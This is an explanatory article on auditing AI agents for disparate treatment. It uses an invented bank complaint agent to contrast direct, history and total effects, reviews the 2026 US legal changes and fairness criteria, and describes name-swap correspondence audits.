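# Measuring disparate treatment in the actions of AI agents

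## Disparate treatment when a system acts instead of scoring

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention the attribute burdens one group more than another. Both ideas come from the law on hiring, lending and housing. Researchers who test software for them have mostly studied programs that give each person a single score or label, such as a credit score, and have compared the results across groups.

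An AI agent is a language model that a company connects to tools and allows to act. It reads a message, picks an action (such as looking up an account, asking a question, paying out money or handing the case to a member of staff), receives the result and picks again until the case closes. People can fare differently at any of these steps.

Take an invented bank whose agent handles complaints about charges. For each complaint the agent first decides whether to ask the customer for documents, and then whether to refund the charge. It asks 20% of customers in group A and 40% of customers in group B. It refunds 90% of those it did not ask and 50% of those it did, whatever their group. Suppose also that the two groups send in complaints of the same kinds and the same merit. For 100 customers from each group, the bank's records would then come out like this:

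| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked for documents | 80 | 60 |
| Refunds among those not asked | 72 | 54 |
| Asked for documents | 20 | 40 |
| Refunds among those asked | 10 | 20 |
| Refunds in all | 82 | 74 |

### Treatment and impact in law

US employment law draws the most explicit distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, enforced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies* describes disparate treatment as policies and decisions that discriminate intentionally, and disparate impact as neutral-looking policies with an unintended adverse effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971),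 a case about diploma and test requirements with no demonstrated link to the jobs in question, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) relates disparate treatment to procedure and disparate impact to outcome, an older contrast in political philosophy.

The bank's figures fit two explanations. The agent may ask group B for documents more often because of the names on the complaints, which would be disparate treatment. Or it may ask every customer whose account is less than a year old, and group B may have more new accounts, which would be a candidate for disparate impact. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would have to change only the cue, meaning the part of the input that signals group membership, and see whether the agent's action changes.

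The experiment shows that the agent acted differently because of the cue, but not that anyone intended this, which matters in disparate treatment law. Lawyers have no settled way of locating intent in a language model.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 (EEOC, 2024), include a rule of thumb for disparate impact called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

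The rule covers employment, so the bank can borrow only its arithmetic. Group B's refund rate is 74/82, or 90%, of group A's, which passes. Not being asked for documents is also a favourable outcome, and there the ratio is 60/80, or 75%, which fails. Under what the guidelines call the "bottom line", agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine the separate steps if the total selection process shows no adverse impact. However, the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim about a test that shut people out earlier in the process.

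An audit finding is therefore evidence, not a legal verdict. A practice that fails a ratio test may still have a business justification. If changing a name changes the agent's action, the audit does not establish who is legally responsible for that action or under which statute.

### The position in late 2026

US federal agencies have moved away from enforcing disparate impact but still treat disparate treatment as a priority. The change began with Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The EEOC (2026) approved a new National Enforcement Plan on June 4, 2026. The commission commits in the plan to not starting or continuing disparate-impact litigation and calls disparate treatment inherently more egregious, according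 to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026).

Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. According to the Justice Department's summary, the office thinks claimants must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less inequality. The employer need only show that the practice is reasonable or useful, or that it furthers a legitimate business aim.

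The EEOC is also moving to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported in July that the federal regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. In October the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the EEOC's abstract of the measure, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

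Credit regulation has changed in the same way. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The amendment removes every reference to disparate impact or an "effects test", wording that dated from 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. If the invented bank's complaints concern credit cards, this is the relevant change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists card lending among the areas likely to be most affected.

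None of this repeals a statute, since only Congress can amend the federal anti-discrimination laws, as Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) points out. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because liability will outlast the guidelines. Disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and under state laws, which Consumer Finance Monitor notes the credit rule does not affect. A company that measures only what federal agencies currently pursue could therefore still lose a private or state case.

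EU law prohibits both kinds of discrimination under other names. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral provision or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The directive sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Its definition of direct discrimination does not require intent, and the words "would be treated" fit the comparison an auditor makes by sending the same complaint under two names.

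### Policy, history and trajectory

An agent's history consists of all the messages, tool results, stored memories and earlier actions of its own that are available to it when it decides what to do. Its action policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks the next action given that history. We write π(a | h) for the probability that the agent takes action a when its history is h. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one case, from the first message to the final outcome.

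The complaint agent's first history, h₁, contains the customer's message and the account record. The average of π(ask | h₁) is 0.2 over the cases in group A and 0.4 over those in group B. The second history, h₂, contains h₁ plus the agent's request for documents, if it made one, and anything the customer sent back. The agent bases its refund decision on h₂.

The words "possibly random" matter because language models usually sample their output, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. A 40% request rate could mean that the agent has a 40% chance of asking each customer in group B, or that it always asks a particular 40% of them and never asks the rest. The group rate is the same in both cases, but the difference might matter to an individual customer who got a request.

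### The usual tests for classifiers

Researchers had standard criteria for fair prediction well before companies put agents to work. Four of them come up constantly.

Demographic parity requires a system to make the favourable decision at the same rate in every group. The complaint agent does not meet this requirement for refunds, because it grants them to 82% of customers in one group and 74% in another.

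Under equalized odds, the rate at which the system grants the favourable decision to people who merit it must be the same in each group, and so must the rate at which it mistakenly grants the decision to people who do not.

Calibration applies to scores. If a system gives each complaint in a set a 70% chance of being justified, about 70% of them should turn out to be justified, in both group A and group B. When complaints are justified more often in one group than in the other, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds.

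A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if the system would have made the same decision had that person's protected attribute been different, along with everything the attribute causes. Changing the name on a file is a weaker intervention. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) swap names in *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of model decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, but explicitly do not claim to establish counterfactual fairness, because a name is only a signal of the attribute.

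Tang and colleagues class demographic parity and equalized odds as associative criteria, defined by correlation or dependence between variables, and counterfactual fairness as a causal one. In the survey's notation, each person has a protected feature A, other features X, a true label Y and a prediction Ŷ. All three criteria assume one recorded prediction per person. Equalized odds and calibration also need a recorded Y, so somebody must eventually find out whether each complaint was justified.

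Researchers in the field's dynamic branch, which Tang and colleagues also review, study how today's decisions change people's later situation. With an agent, one decision can change the next within a single case.

### What a comparison of scores leaves out

Some of an agent's actions are neither a yes nor a no. The complaint agent might refund half the charge, pass the case to a supervisor, or request a bank statement. To apply demographic parity, an auditor has to classify these actions as favourable or unfavourable, and the classification can determine the result. Passing a case to a supervisor, for example, may lead to a full refund or only to a delay. Approvals can also differ in their terms. In the lending task that Morla and colleagues built, the model returns an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5 with its decision, because an approved applicant can still be penalised with a worse rate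 than their qualifications warrant.

One action can also affect the next. Suppose an auditor tests only the refund step, giving the agent pairs of complete files that are identical except for the customer's group. The agent refunds 90% of customers in both groups when the file contains no document request, and 50% in both when it contains one. The auditor would find no difference and might report that the agent treats the groups alike. But the agent itself produced those files, and it asked group B for documents twice as often. Group B customers were therefore twice as likely to face the 50% refund rate, and the table shows that they received eight fewer refunds per hundred. A single-step comparison can't determine how to divide this gap between the steps, because that depends on the sequence of decisions.

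Refusals drop out of the data in a different way. A second version of the agent might request no documents but turn away 5 of every 100 customers in group A and 15 of every 100 in group B at the start, with a message that it cannot help. If it then refunds 80% of the remaining customers in each group, the recorded decisions will show a refund rate of 80% for both groups, but the rates among everyone who complained will be 76% for group A and 68% for group B. The customers it turned away have no score, and nobody will learn whether their complaints were justified, so criteria that depend on a true label cannot count them either. The EEOC guidelines partly address missing data in employment. If an employer has kept no impact records and a group is under-represented in its workforce, agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of records. A bank that logs only completed decisions could face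 a similar inference.

Finally, an agent can treat two groups differently and still give them equal outcomes. If the agent in the original example instead refunded 90% of customers in both groups, whether or not it asked them for documents, it would meet demographic parity exactly. It would still ask 40 of every 100 customers in group B to find and upload documents, compared with 20 of every 100 in group A. Those extra 20 people would spend time on the request and wait longer for their money. Under the bottom-line clause, an agency applying the employment guidelines to this process would normally look no further than the equal refund rates. But if the agent made the extra requests because of customers' names, those customers would have a complaint about disparate treatment despite the equal refund rates.

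### Why equal answers do not guarantee equal actions

Asking a model about groups directly would take less work than testing its actions. Several established benchmarks, such as BBQ and StereoSet, do something close to this by grading a model's choices among pieces of text that carry stereotypes. A model that does well on them gives even-handed answers to those questions, but there are a few reasons why it may not act even-handedly.

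The simplest reason a model's answers about fair treatment may not match its actions is that the inputs differ. A question about whether banks should demand more proof from one group names the group explicitly, and the model's training may well have covered similar questions. A complaint about a late fee, signed with a name, doesn't bring up the treatment of groups. The model's answer to the question doesn't constrain how it handles the complaint.

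Small differences in a model's estimates can also become large differences in an agent's actions. Suppose a model estimates a 49% chance that a file needs further documents when it carries one name and a 51% chance when it carries another. Judged by these estimates, the model would look nearly impartial. But if the agent's software requests documents whenever the figure exceeds 50%, the first customer never receives a request and the second always does. Decisions can also hide a difference in scores, as when a model rates two job candidates 70 and 75 but advances both.

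Morla and colleagues call the first of these patterns masking, where a model's text shows parity but its actions do not. Masking is a hypothesis from their own framework, and they report that the four models they tested did not show it in the way the framework predicts, so any claim that it is common calls for caution. Their test was also limited as a test of agents because each condition used a single call to the model. In the condition where the model could request more information, the request went unanswered and the model decided anyway. An agent that waits for the documents and reads them before deciding has more steps at which a small difference could grow, but how often this happens is not yet known.

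## Choosing which disparity to measure in a sequence of decisions

An auditor of the complaint agent could correctly report a gap of 20 percentage points, 8 points or zero. The agent's rate of asking for documents is 20 points higher for group B than for group A, and its refund rate is 8 points lower. But it refunds both groups at the same rate when their files show the same record of requests. Each gap measures something different, so the auditor has to decide what to measure before collecting data.

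### Direct, history and total effects

The direct effect is the change in one action when the cue changes and the rest of the history stays fixed. To measure it for the document request, an auditor sends the agent the same complaint and account record under two names and compares how often it asks for documents. For the refund decision, the auditor also has to keep fixed any earlier request by the agent and whatever the customer sent back. One way to do this is replay, which means re-running an agent from a recorded point after editing one part of the record.

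The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cue changes at the start and everything after it is allowed to differ. The agent may ask for more information, the customer may reply differently, and either may affect the refund decision.

Suppose the names on the complaints are the only reason the agent asks group B more often. Each group's refund rate is then an average over customers the agent did not ask and customers it did:

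Group A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82

Group B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74

The total effect on refunds is 8 points, and all of it is a history effect, a change in an action that occurs because the cue led to a different history. The agent makes 20 more requests per hundred customers in group B, and the refund rate is 40 points lower when it makes a request, which gives a difference of 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 points.

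| Quantity | What the auditor changes | What stays fixed | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on requests | The cue | The rest of the message and the account record | 20 points |
| Direct effect on refunds | The cue | Everything before the refund decision, including any request | 0 points |
| History effect on refunds | The history, from the one that A's cue produces to the one that B's produces | The cue at the refund step | 8 points |
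| Total effect on refunds | The cue, at the start | The original facts of the complaint | 8 points |

The sum comes out this neatly only because the refund step ignores the cue. Suppose the agent instead refunded 50% of the group A customers it had asked and 40% of the group B customers it had asked. Group B's overall refund rate would fall to 70%, making the total effect 12 points. With group A's mix of histories, the direct effect on refunds would be 2 points (a 10-point lower refund rate for 20% of customers) and the history effect 10. With group B's mix, the direct effect would be 4 points and the history effect 8. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so an auditor who reports one should say which group's histories it used.

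The total effect of a cue can also differ from the gap in the bank's records. If the extra requests come from a rule about new accounts rather than from names, the gap in the records is still 8 points, but the total effect of the cue is zero.

### Equal treatment now or equal groups later

All of these effects concern people whose complaints the agent is handling now. Much of the research on sequential decisions instead studies how the decisions affect each group over time. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, treat short-term and long-term fairness as separate requirements. Short-term fairness means that outcomes, or the performance of the decision rule, are equal between groups for the people taking part in a given period. Long-term fairness means that the groups have equal distributions of features, such as credit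 scores, at some later point. A bank that sets different loan thresholds for two groups so that both get loans at the same rate satisfies a short-term criterion, but it may do nothing to bring their credit scores closer together.

The best-known result on this subject is that a short-term criterion can make the later state worse. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends once and then observes what happens to its borrowers' credit scores. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses them. The average change in a group's score is

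Δμ = Σ p(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where p(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in such a borrower's score. (The symbol p replaces the paper's π, which stands for the agent's policy here.)

Some invented numbers show how the result comes about. Say repayment adds 50 points to a score and default takes away 100, so a loan helps the average borrower only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank has more at stake, since a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and it breaks even at 80%. In the disadvantaged group, 20 people in 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 55% chance. If the bank lends to the safest borrowers first, the group's average score changes as follows:

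| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable rate) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +3.25 |
| 100% | −0.25 |

A rule that makes the bank lend to both groups at the same rate could put this group in any of the lower three rows. At 50%, the rule helps the group. At 80%, the group still improves, but by less than it would if the bank simply maximized profit, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100%, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, because the bank then sets the common rate mostly to suit the other group.

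Equalising the rate at which the bank lends to people who would repay has the same range of possible results. It sometimes avoids harm that equal lending rates would cause, but it can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Liu and colleagues found that both criteria cause harm under fewer conditions if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, which is a common error.

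The model is simplified. It covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no average effect on the score of the person refused, and that the effect of a loan on later scores is known. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes the last assumption with a method that needs only data on how people fared after an existing system's decisions, such as their savings rate two years after a loan decision.

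Researchers mostly use simulation to look more than one round ahead. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) released ML Fairness Gym, a set of simulated environments described in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The environments include a bank lending to people according to their apparent creditworthiness, an agent deciding which sites to monitor for incidents, colleges admitting students who can pay to improve their applications, and a health authority distributing vaccines during an epidemic. A more recent lending simulation, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), fits the distinction Hu and colleagues draw. Its fairness-adjusted model narrowed the gap in approvals, but the gap in credit scores persisted over repeated rounds of lending.

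Simulations like these show what could happen under stated rules of change, but they can't establish that a particular bank's customers follow those rules. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, takes its rules from existing studies of those systems and acknowledges that its results are only as good as its model of the environment.

Real data are incomplete because a decision also determines what the decision-maker learns. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and that it may know least about groups it has excluded in the past. The same problem arises in hiring. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. An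 algorithm that deliberately selected some less familiar candidates for interview more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected and raised the quality of the selection. Conventional prediction algorithms also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

For the complaint agent, a long-term measure might be the share of each group still paying wrongly applied charges after a year. If customers in group B tire of document requests and stop complaining, their group's share could grow even as the agent's monthly refund rates appear to improve. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure disparate treatment. The groups' shares could diverge for reasons unrelated to the agent, or stay equal while the agent treats individuals differently because of their names.

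Long-term measures also depend on what a group is compared with. Liu and colleagues compare a group with its own past, while Hu and colleagues compare two groups with each other at a later date. These comparisons can give different results, because a group's scores can rise while it falls further behind the other group.

### Equalising rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, including results that come several steps later. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), which opened this line of research, defines fairness in terms of those rewards. It requires that an algorithm never prefer one action to another if the other has the higher long-term reward. The paper proves that any algorithm that satisfies this constraint exactly while it learns needs time exponential in the number of states to get meaningfully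 close to the best policy. An approximate version of the constraint reduces this to polynomial time.

As Hu and colleagues observe, the definition does not refer to demographic groups. This makes it a poor choice for an audit of disparate treatment. If the bank rewards its agent for saving money, and asking group B for documents saves money because many of those customers give up, then an agent that asks group B more often satisfies the constraint because it is choosing the action with the higher reward.

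Return parity, a later idea, does compare groups. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a limit on the difference between two groups' expected total rewards under a policy. If the reward stands for what the customer gets out of the process, it can put refunds and burdens on one scale. For example, if a refund counts as 1 and a document request as −0.1, an average customer in group A receives 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80, and one in group B receives 0.74 − 0.04 = 0.70. The gap is then 10 points, up from 8 for refunds alone. It also stays above zero for the version of the agent that refunds both groups equally but asks group B for documents more often. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the −0.1. A customer with a scanner at home might choose a different value from one who has to take a morning off work to find a bank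 statement.

### Counterfactually fair policies

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended counterfactual fairness from single predictions to sequences of decisions. Its example is PowerED, a trial that tried to reduce opioid misuse among at-risk patients. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement learning system assigned each patient an automated call of less than 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the system allocated it partly based on the pain patients reported.

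Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain. A system that relies on reported pain may therefore rate Hispanic patients as needing less help and give them fewer live calls, even if it has no record of who is Hispanic.

In the definition, Z is the sensitive attribute, and z is the value it has for the person in question. S, A and R are the person's state (here, reported pain), the system's action and the reward. The history h at time t contains z, all states so far, and all earlier actions and rewards. U stands for background factors that the model does not explain, such as whatever makes one patient report more pain than others in the same group. A decision rule π at time t is counterfactually fair if, for every action a and every other value z′ that the attribute could take,

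P( A^(Z←z′)(U(h)) = a ) = P( A^(Z←z)(U(h)) = a ).

The right-hand side is the probability that the rule picks action a for this person as they are. The left-hand side is the probability that it would pick a for the same person, with the same background factors and the same past actions by the system, if their attribute had been z′ all along. The person's states and rewards may differ between the two sides. A policy is counterfactually fair if its decision rule meets the condition at every step.

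Nobody observes the same person with attribute z′, so Wang and colleagues infer the history that person would have had, using Judea Pearl's three steps. The first step, abduction, infers the background factors from the recorded history. The second, action, sets the attribute to z′. The third, prediction, runs the model forward with the same background factors and past actions to find what the person's states would have been and how the rule would respond to them.

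Suppose, with invented figures, that Hispanic patients report an average pain of 4 in the first week, other patients report an average of 6, and one Hispanic patient reports 5. Abduction gives this patient a background factor of +1, because the report is one point above the group's average. Action changes the ethnicity, and prediction gives 6 + 1 = 7. The decision rule receives both numbers, 5 and 7. It would receive the same pair for a non-Hispanic patient who reported 7, so it has to treat the two patients alike. Suppose the patient then gets a live call in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. After the call, a Hispanic patient who started at 5 would report 4 on average the following week, and a non-Hispanic patient who started at 7 would report 6. If the real patient reports 4.5, half a point above average, the counterfactual report is 6.5. Each week's estimate builds on the one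 before, so errors can carry forward.

The method rests on four assumptions:

- Once the recorded history is taken into account, nothing unrecorded influences both the system's action and what happens next.
- The next state and reward depend only on the current state, the current action and the attribute, and not on anything earlier.
- The recorded history determines the background factors exactly.
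- The background factors add to the state and the reward, as the +1 does above.

The first holds automatically in PowerED because the system that chose the calls used only recorded information. Wang and colleagues concede that the last can be restrictive.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the definition but replaces the last assumption. It assumes that each part of the state depends on a single background number and always rises with it, so a person keeps the same rank when the attribute changes. Suppose Hispanic patients' reports are spread evenly from 3 to 5 and other patients' reports from 2 to 10. A Hispanic patient who reports 4.5 is at the 75th percentile. The additive method would put this patient's counterfactual report at 6.5, half a point above the other group's average. Matching ranks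 puts it at 8, the other group's 75th percentile. The choice of method matters whenever the groups' reports differ in spread as well as in average.

Both teams used data from the same 207 PowerED patients to estimate how often a policy's action would differ between the real and the counterfactual world. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of ethnicity, the figure was 39% for a policy that used ethnicity, 21% for one that left it out, and 16% for their own method. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, leaving ethnicity out gave 17%, the additive method gave 18%, and matching ranks gave 10%. For sex, matching ranks gave the highest figure, 9%, compared with 6% for leaving sex out and 7% for the additive method.

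Leaving the attribute out removed most of the measured unfairness in both papers, but what remained was large enough to matter for ethnicity. The comparison between the two repair methods is weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues had to calculate the counterfactual worlds with their own method, and then judged the other methods against those worlds. A policy that picked calls at random had zero measured unfairness in both analyses, so a counterfactually fair policy is not necessarily a good one.

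Because the definition requires "the same past actions", the test of the complaint agent's refund step compares a customer in group B whom the agent asked for documents with the same customer in group A, whom the agent also asked. If the reply is the same, the refund chance is 50% either way and the step passes. The request step fails, at 40% against 20%, so the whole policy fails. The criterion therefore identifies the faulty step but doesn't measure the resulting 8-point reduction in group B's refund rate.

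Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed because otherwise whether a policy counted as fair would depend on the older policy that generated the data. They also offer a stricter definition, under which the action must be the same whatever the system did earlier. The agent's refund step fails this definition because requesting documents lowers the refund rate from 90% to 50%. Any agent that properly took account of the documents it requested would also fail, so the stricter definition is hard to recommend for a process like this one.

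#### Why this is more than a ban on disparate treatment

A system that never sees a patient's ethnicity and responds in the same way to equal pain reports does not treat anyone differently because of ethnicity in the ordinary sense, since changing the ethnicity on the file would change nothing. The system still fails the counterfactual test, because ethnicity influences what patients report and the reports influence the calls. The criterion removes this indirect effect of ethnicity as well as any direct one. In the bank, if group B has newer accounts because of race, a rule about new accounts would fail in the same way, although it never mentions race.

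This may be the right standard for allocating counselling, but it is a demanding one for a bank under a law against disparate treatment, and meeting it could create a legal problem. To adjust a patient's pain report, the system has to use the patient's ethnicity. Two patients who both report 5 can then get different calls because one is Hispanic. Liu and colleagues similarly note that lending thresholds that depend on group may face legal challenges.

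Both methods also need numbers to add to or rank, such as pain scores, but a complaint agent's state is mostly text. There is no obvious way to work out what a customer would have written had they belonged to another group. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the effect of changing only the name on a complaint. This requires no model of how race or sex shapes people's lives, but it leaves out every other influence of race or sex.

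### Actions with a size

The calculations so far have treated a refund as a yes or a no, but many actions also set quantities, such as the amount and interest rate of a loan. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness studies often wrongly treat such terms as facts about the applicant. The data list a loan's size and duration alongside the applicant's income and savings, but the bank helps decide the loan's size and duration.

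Majumdar and colleagues define two measures. Total treatment disparity is the expected difference between the terms a person received and the terms they would have received in the other group, including differences that arise through income or other circumstances. Direct treatment disparity, which they link to disparate treatment, holds those circumstances fixed and corresponds to a direct effect as defined above. Total treatment disparity is broader than the total effect of a cue, because changing the name on a complaint doesn't change the customer's income.

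In New York mortgage data from 2017, the estimated total disparity was about $29,500, meaning the median woman's loan would have been that much larger if she were a man. The direct disparity was about $6,700. In Texas, the total disparity was $19,400 and the direct disparity was $2,700. Most of the gap in both states therefore arose through applicants' recorded circumstances. In a third dataset, from the lender Home Credit, the two measures had opposite signs: women would have borrowed about 7,900 rupees more as men by the total measure, and about 800 rupees less by the direct one. Reporting only one of these numbers could give a misleading account of that lender.

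These estimates come from past records and assume that the data include everything the lender used to set the terms. Majumdar and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a lender examining its own decisions. They caution that an outside auditor may not see all the information behind a loan, and that circumstances missing from the data can distort the direct measure.

A yes-or-no measure of whether the complaint agent gave a refund would miss differences in the amount. Suppose every charge is $40, and the agent gives full refunds in group A but only $36 refunds in group B. The average payment per complaint is 0.82 × $40 = $32.80 for group A and 0.74 × $36 = $26.64 for group B. Of the $6.16 difference, $3.20 comes from refunding a smaller share of group B and $2.96 from giving smaller refunds. The averages have to include everyone who complained, because an auditor who looked only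 at customers with refunds would find a gap of $4 and would be comparing two sets of people whom the agent had already selected differently.

### Which quantity suits whom

A regulator's choice depends on the law it enforces. For disparate impact, the relevant figure is the gap between groups, 82% against 74%, whatever its cause. For disparate treatment, the total effect of the cue is a better starting point, because it includes all the harm that the agent's response to a name eventually causes. The regulator should measure this effect on burdens as well as refunds. It would also need the direct effect on requests to identify the practice responsible, because the bank would pass a test of the refund step alone.

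Checking which data the agent receives is not enough either. US fair lending law has traditionally scrutinised a model's inputs, but Lee and colleagues argue that a regulator learns little this way about systems that learn by trial and error, because they can decide differently on the same inputs. The same applies to language models that sample their actions.

Direct effects at each step are more useful to a developer because they show what to repair. The bank's developers could close the refund gap by making the refund decision ignore whether the agent had asked for documents, but 20 extra people per hundred in group B would still have to look for bank statements. If they instead lowered group B's document request rate to 20%, its refund rate would rise to 82% and both gaps would close. Either repair brings the total effect on refunds to zero, so a developer who tracked only that effect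 could not tell the two repairs apart.

A complainant wants to know about one case, and group rates give little information about it. Suppose the agent has asked a customer in group B for documents, and the request has lowered her chance of a refund from 90% to 50%. The agent asks 40 in 100 customers under group B names and 20 in 100 under group A names. Her chance with a group A name depends on how many of those 20 would also be among the 40. If all of them would, there is an even chance that the agent would have asked her anyway, and her refund chance would have been 70%. If none of them would, it would have been 90%. If the agent in effect makes a fresh random choice for each complaint, with the same odds for everyone under a given name, it would have been 82%.

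All three possibilities produce the same table of group results. To narrow the range for her, someone would have to run her own complaint through the agent many times under each name.

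## Building cases that differ only in the affected person's apparent identity

To run one complaint under several names, an auditor needs a matched set, copies of one case that differ only in the cue. Building the set takes work because a customer's identity can show in many places. The name may appear in the signature, the account record and the email address, and the complaint itself may mention a husband or a women's college.

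### From résumés to language models

The method comes from the correspondence audit, in which a researcher sends decision-makers written applications that differ only in signs of race or sex and compares the replies. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent US employers résumés with the same credentials under either white-associated names, such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, or African-American-associated names, such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. Employers called back the applicants with white-associated names more often.

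Other researchers have sent people instead of letters. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a study of car dealers in which testers of similar age, education and attractiveness drove up in similar rented cars and bargained from a script. Matching people this closely is difficult. A language model is easier to test because it reads only text, so the researcher controls everything it receives. It can also rate the same application thousands of times, and if each run starts afresh, earlier runs don't affect later ones.

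Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used real applications to apply the method to models that rated candidates for teaching jobs. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes how the team obtained 1,373 applications from a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. They first compared a model's ratings of the actual applicants and found gaps between groups, but could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

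The team then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two sexes, for a total of 6,408. Each group therefore had the same qualifications. According to the paper's supplemental material, the team changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random regardless of race or sex. Eleven models then rated each version from 1 to 5 on whether the district should hire the candidate.

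The models rated women slightly above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly above White ones. If the district had hired everyone above a given score, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. The pattern persisted when Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on one model, GPT-3.5, with reworded prompts, with an instruction to follow EEOC guidance, and with a mostly White West Virginia district in place of the Texas one. They suspect it comes from the late stage of training in which developers try to correct a model's biases.

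These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the direction of bias varied even among models of that period. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A bank therefore can't infer from hiring studies which customers its complaint agent will favour.

A correspondence audit also can't detect responses to anything the researcher doesn't vary. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications, a simple statistical model could predict both almost as well as before, and the gaps in GPT-3.5's recommendations changed little. An agent that ignored names but responded to a customer's neighbourhood or way of writing would pass an audit that varied only names.

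### Four ways to signal identity

Researchers usually vary the person's name, because almost every case file contains one. Gaebler and colleagues took names from North Carolina's voter file, using a statistical model to pick the 20 pairs of first and last names most strongly associated with each group.

A stated attribute, such as a note that the customer is a Black man, leaves less doubt about the person's identity. Few people state their race when disputing a late fee, but an agent might have such a note in its stored memory of a customer. Dialect and writing style are more natural cues, but the auditor has to rewrite the complaint itself to include them. The auditor can also attach a prior conversation by someone whose race and sex are known. This suits an agent that remembers past chats, but it adds a lot of text on other subjects.

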